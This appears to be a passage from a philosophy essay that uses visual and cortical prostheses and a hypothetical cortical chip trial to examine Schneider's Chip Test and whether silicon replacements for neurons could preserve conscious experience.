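Other devices bypass the eye and optic nerve and stimulate the visual cortex, which makes people see spots of light called phosphenes. A phosphene's position depends on where the electrode lies in the cortex's map of the visual field. Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues (2021), in *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*, implanted 96 electrodes in a completely blind 57-year-old for six months. According to the *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*, 88 of the electrodes produced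 phosphenes. After training, the volunteer recognised only five letters (I, L, C, V and O), according to *Clinical Progress and Optimization of Information Processing in Artificial Visual Prostheses*. The same paper reports that users of such a device described the phosphenes as flickering points like stars, some of them coloured.

Better electrodes may not be enough to make prosthetic vision look like normal sight. Fine and Boynton (2024) simulated stimulation of V1 in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects* and concluded that the cortex's own organisation will probably limit the quality of prosthetic vision for the foreseeable future.

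| Device | What it takes over from | Living tissue that does the later work |
|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | Hair cells | Auditory nerve, brainstem, auditory cortex |
| PRIMA | Light-sensitive cells at the centre of the retina | Inner retina, optic nerve, visual cortex |
| Cortical electrodes | Eye and optic nerve | Visual cortex |

### Why input is not enough

These devices show that artificial signals can lead to experience. This does not show that the devices are conscious, since sunlight also leads to experience without being conscious. In every row of the table, living neurons receive the signals and do whatever produces the experience. Both functionalists and people who think that only living neurons can support consciousness should therefore expect the devices to work, so the devices' success is not evidence for either view.

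The devices also depend on cortical neurons, which are the neurons the replacement debate is mainly about. *Advances in neuroprostheses* notes that cortical implants might help with most kinds of acquired blindness, but not with blindness caused by damage to the cortex. If a stroke has destroyed all of someone's V1, an electrode placed there would have no neurons to stimulate.

Implants can still narrow down which tissue matters. If stimulating the cortex makes a person with no working optic nerve see a star, a working optic nerve is not part of what makes up that experience. A future chip might go further by replacing the dead part of a stroke patient's V1. It would receive signals from the thalamus, process them as V1 does and pass the results to other visual areas. If the patient then said that her blind patch had gone, living V1 tissue would evidently not be necessary for that report.

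It would be harder to establish whether living V1 tissue is necessary for seeing, because reports become open to dispute once a device replaces neurons that might produce experience. Nobody has much reason to doubt a PRIMA user who reports a white pattern, because the user's cortex is intact. But someone who thinks that living V1 tissue helps to produce visual experience could doubt the patient with the V1 chip. On that view, she might have the opposite of blindsight, claiming to see when she has no visual experience.

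Researchers can often settle doubts about a report by testing what the person can do. In *The unexpected sight*, Alfaro, Soo and colleagues (2026) describe a 65-year-old man who had been blind for more than three years from damage to both optic nerves. Two days after surgeons implanted electrodes in his visual cortex, he said that he could see lights and people moving. The researchers told him that such implants can cause spontaneous flashes. When he insisted that he could see, one of them held an arm in different positions, and he described the position correctly every time. He had regained some natural sight, which was present even when the electrodes were switched off and remained after surgeons removed them.

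Because this is a single case, it is unclear how much the stimulation contributed to his recovery. But the test with the arm worked because he could now do something he could not do before. A chip that perfectly replaced part of the brain would leave a person's abilities the same whether or not it had removed any experience, so a test like this could not check the person's report.

### Schneider's Chip Test

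The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a Chip Test in her 2019 book *Artificial You* that relies on a person's report of their own experience. As Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) describe it in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, a doctor temporarily suppresses one small region of the person's brain while a silicon chip does that region's work. The person then checks their experience for anything missing, as someone with a brain injury might notice a blind patch or a loss of colour. If they find a loss, they report it and the procedure stops. Otherwise the doctor replaces another region, and so on until the whole brain is silicon. If the person never notices a loss, Schneider would conclude that the chips can support consciousness.

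She thinks the person's reports during the replacement are more reliable than a report at the end, because a fully silicon system with no experience might also say "yes, I'm still conscious". She considers one small replacement unlikely to end consciousness, so any loss of experience would be gradual and the person would have a chance to notice it. Each chip must therefore be smaller than any region that the theories under test treat as crucial.

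Small V1 lesions cause small scotomas, which gives some support to the idea that experience would disappear bit by bit. But a person may not notice even a large loss, as many people with hemianopia show, and someone with a good chip would make no mistakes that could reveal the loss.

### Who would the test convince?

Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the Chip Test has an "audience problem". People who already believe silicon can support consciousness don't need the test. People who doubt that it can think a silicon brain might claim to be conscious when it isn't, and they should have the same doubt about a partly silicon brain.

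They illustrate this with a simplified model of introspection, in which one part of the brain, the introspection module, detects what a person is experiencing by querying other regions. Region B normally produces the experience of thirst. Suppose a chip replaces region B and sends out the same signals, including the answers to the module's queries. The module gets the usual answer, so whether or not the thirst has gone, the person sincerely says that they still feel thirsty.

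Real introspection is surely more complicated, but the objection assumes only that it depends on signals from the regions that chips replace. Defining introspection as a process that can't be wrong doesn't help, because a doubter could then say that the person had stopped introspecting and was doing something else that produced the same words. Replacing the brain slowly doesn't solve the problem either, since people can fall into error gradually as well as suddenly.

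Schneider could point out that after the first few chips, nearly all of the person's brain is still living, including the parts that introspect. But this is also true in the region B example, where a living introspection module gets a wrong answer because it receives the usual signal.

Schneider could give a better reply based on her view that silicon chips will differ from neurons in their fine details, whatever engineers do. A chip might copy everything a region does for speech and action but leave out some detail that introspection depends on. The person might then notice a loss, so a report that nothing had changed would show that the chip had preserved whatever introspection detects.

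This makes the test informative about function, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks a chip could function correctly and still lack experience. Udell and Schwitzgebel accept a modest use of the test. A supporter of integrated information theory, for example, might worry that a silicon brain would behave normally without the feedback connections the theory requires. Replacing the brain gradually might reveal a difference that would be hard to detect from the finished system's behaviour.

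### Can silicon do everything a neuron does?

Chalmers discusses chips that do the same job as the neurons they replace, as do Udell and Schwitzgebel. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) denies that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate of a brain in another material makes sense. A neuron's function includes exactly when it fires, how its timing relates to that of other neurons and how it changes with use. A chip can match these more or less closely, but there is no level of detail at which it has "the same function". He credits the philosopher Rosa Cao, whose main paper on the subject is *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022).

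Godfrey-Smith quotes Ned Block's point that neurons also affect one another through chemicals that spread slowly in the surrounding fluid, and through openings that let many kinds of molecules pass directly between cells. Block thinks all of this may be difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space, though he sets the problem aside for the sake of argument.

Godfrey-Smith expects small differences to accumulate as chips replace more neurons, until both behaviour and experience change. Chalmers has replied that neurons are noisy. The same neuron in the same situation might fire slightly earlier or later, so a chip only has to behave as the neuron might have.

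This reply is stronger if the chips' timing errors are random than if they are consistent. Suppose that a signal passes through 100 neurons in a row and that each one's timing varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond. The signal's arrival time then has a standard deviation of √100 × 1 = 10 milliseconds. If chips add their own random errors of 0.1 milliseconds each, the standard deviation rises to √(100 × (1² + 0.1²)) ≈ 10.05 milliseconds, a change hardly anyone could detect. But if every chip is always 0.1 milliseconds late, the delays add up and the signal arrives 10 milliseconds late on average, a shift as large as the natural variation.

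Engineers could presumably correct a constant delay. Godfrey-Smith's main answer to Chalmers is that neurons' own activity continually changes them, so even small differences compound over time. This is probably true, but a living brain would also have developed differently if its noise had been different. The important question is whether a brain with chips would develop in ways the original could not have.

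Godfrey-Smith also suggests that experience depends partly on large-scale electrical rhythms, which arise from the combined activity of many cells. A chip that copied a neuron's firing but not its weaker electrical activity might disturb these rhythms. In one experiment he describes, a rhythm in fruit flies' brains became synchronised with the flicker of whichever object the flies were attending to. But this connects the rhythms with attention, which in a fly may not tell us much about experience.

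Godfrey-Smith disagrees with Chalmers for a different reason than Searle does. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel separates the view that computers can't match what conscious animals do from the view that they could match it and still lack experience. He tentatively attributes the first view to Godfrey-Smith and the second to Searle. If Godfrey-Smith is right, nobody could be quite like Joe, because the chips would change how a person functions. Replacement would then resemble a mild brain injury, as in Searle's case of chips that work badly.

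### Three possible results

Suppose surgeons could implant a chip that takes over from a small part of the visual cortex and can be switched on and off. A trial of the chip could have three main results.

| Result | View it would favour | Why it would not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drops and the person reports a loss | Silicon can't do all that neurons do, if improved chips keep failing | The chip may be badly made |
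| Performance stays normal but the person reports a loss | Experience depends on details that ordinary tests miss | The details could be functional or biological |
| Nothing changes | Silicon can do this region's work | Experience could have gone without affecting the report |

The first result would look like an ordinary lesion. One failure would be little evidence about silicon, and Schneider accepts that only a long record of failures would justify attributing them to the material rather than to poor engineering. Even a failed chip could be useful because it would let researchers study many degrees of loss in one person. They could make a chip pass on the signals of 90 percent of the neurons it replaced, then 80 percent, and so on, and record what the person could see each time. They could also look for a sudden drop between two nearly identical settings. This would test premise 1, the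 claim that people lose conscious abilities in small steps, far more directly than any existing case.

The second result would be the most surprising, but it would not show that experience had faded while function stayed the same. If the chip sent exactly the usual signals, the person would say the same things as they would have without it. So if the person reported a loss, either the chip had changed some signal, or the person had expected a loss and imagined one.

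Experimenters could guard against imagined differences by switching the chip on and off without telling the person. They might present two intervals, one with the chip on, and ask which looked different from normal. Someone guessing would get 60 or more right out of 100 only about 3 percent of the time. This test relies on memory, however, because the person must compare what they see with what they saw earlier. A chip serving only one half of the visual field would allow a direct comparison. Experimenters could move a coloured object across the midline, as doctors do to detect colour loss in half the field. If the object's colour vanished on the side served by the chip, but the person could still name the colour correctly, the chip would have produced something like blindsight for colour.

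Researchers could then try to find out which signal had changed. If a more precise chip made the reported loss disappear, timing or some other functional detail would explain the report. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living neurons could still say that the better chip had changed only what the person reported, not their experience.

The third result would count against the prediction that silicon parts must noticeably change how a person functions, at least for that region and during the trial. Even if repeated many times, the trial would not distinguish between functionalism and the view that experience disappears unnoticed when living neurons are lost, because both predict that the person will notice nothing.

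It could, however, be evidence against Searle's story of a patient who knows he is going blind but can't say so. Suppose the trial replaced only visual areas and left the patient's memory intact. If he had been horrified while the chip was on, he should be able to remember and report it once the surgeons switched his own neurons back on. Chalmers would expect no such memory, since he denies that the patient could form the belief that he was going blind. Both functionalists and most people who think experience needs living neurons would find a memory of the horror hard to explain.
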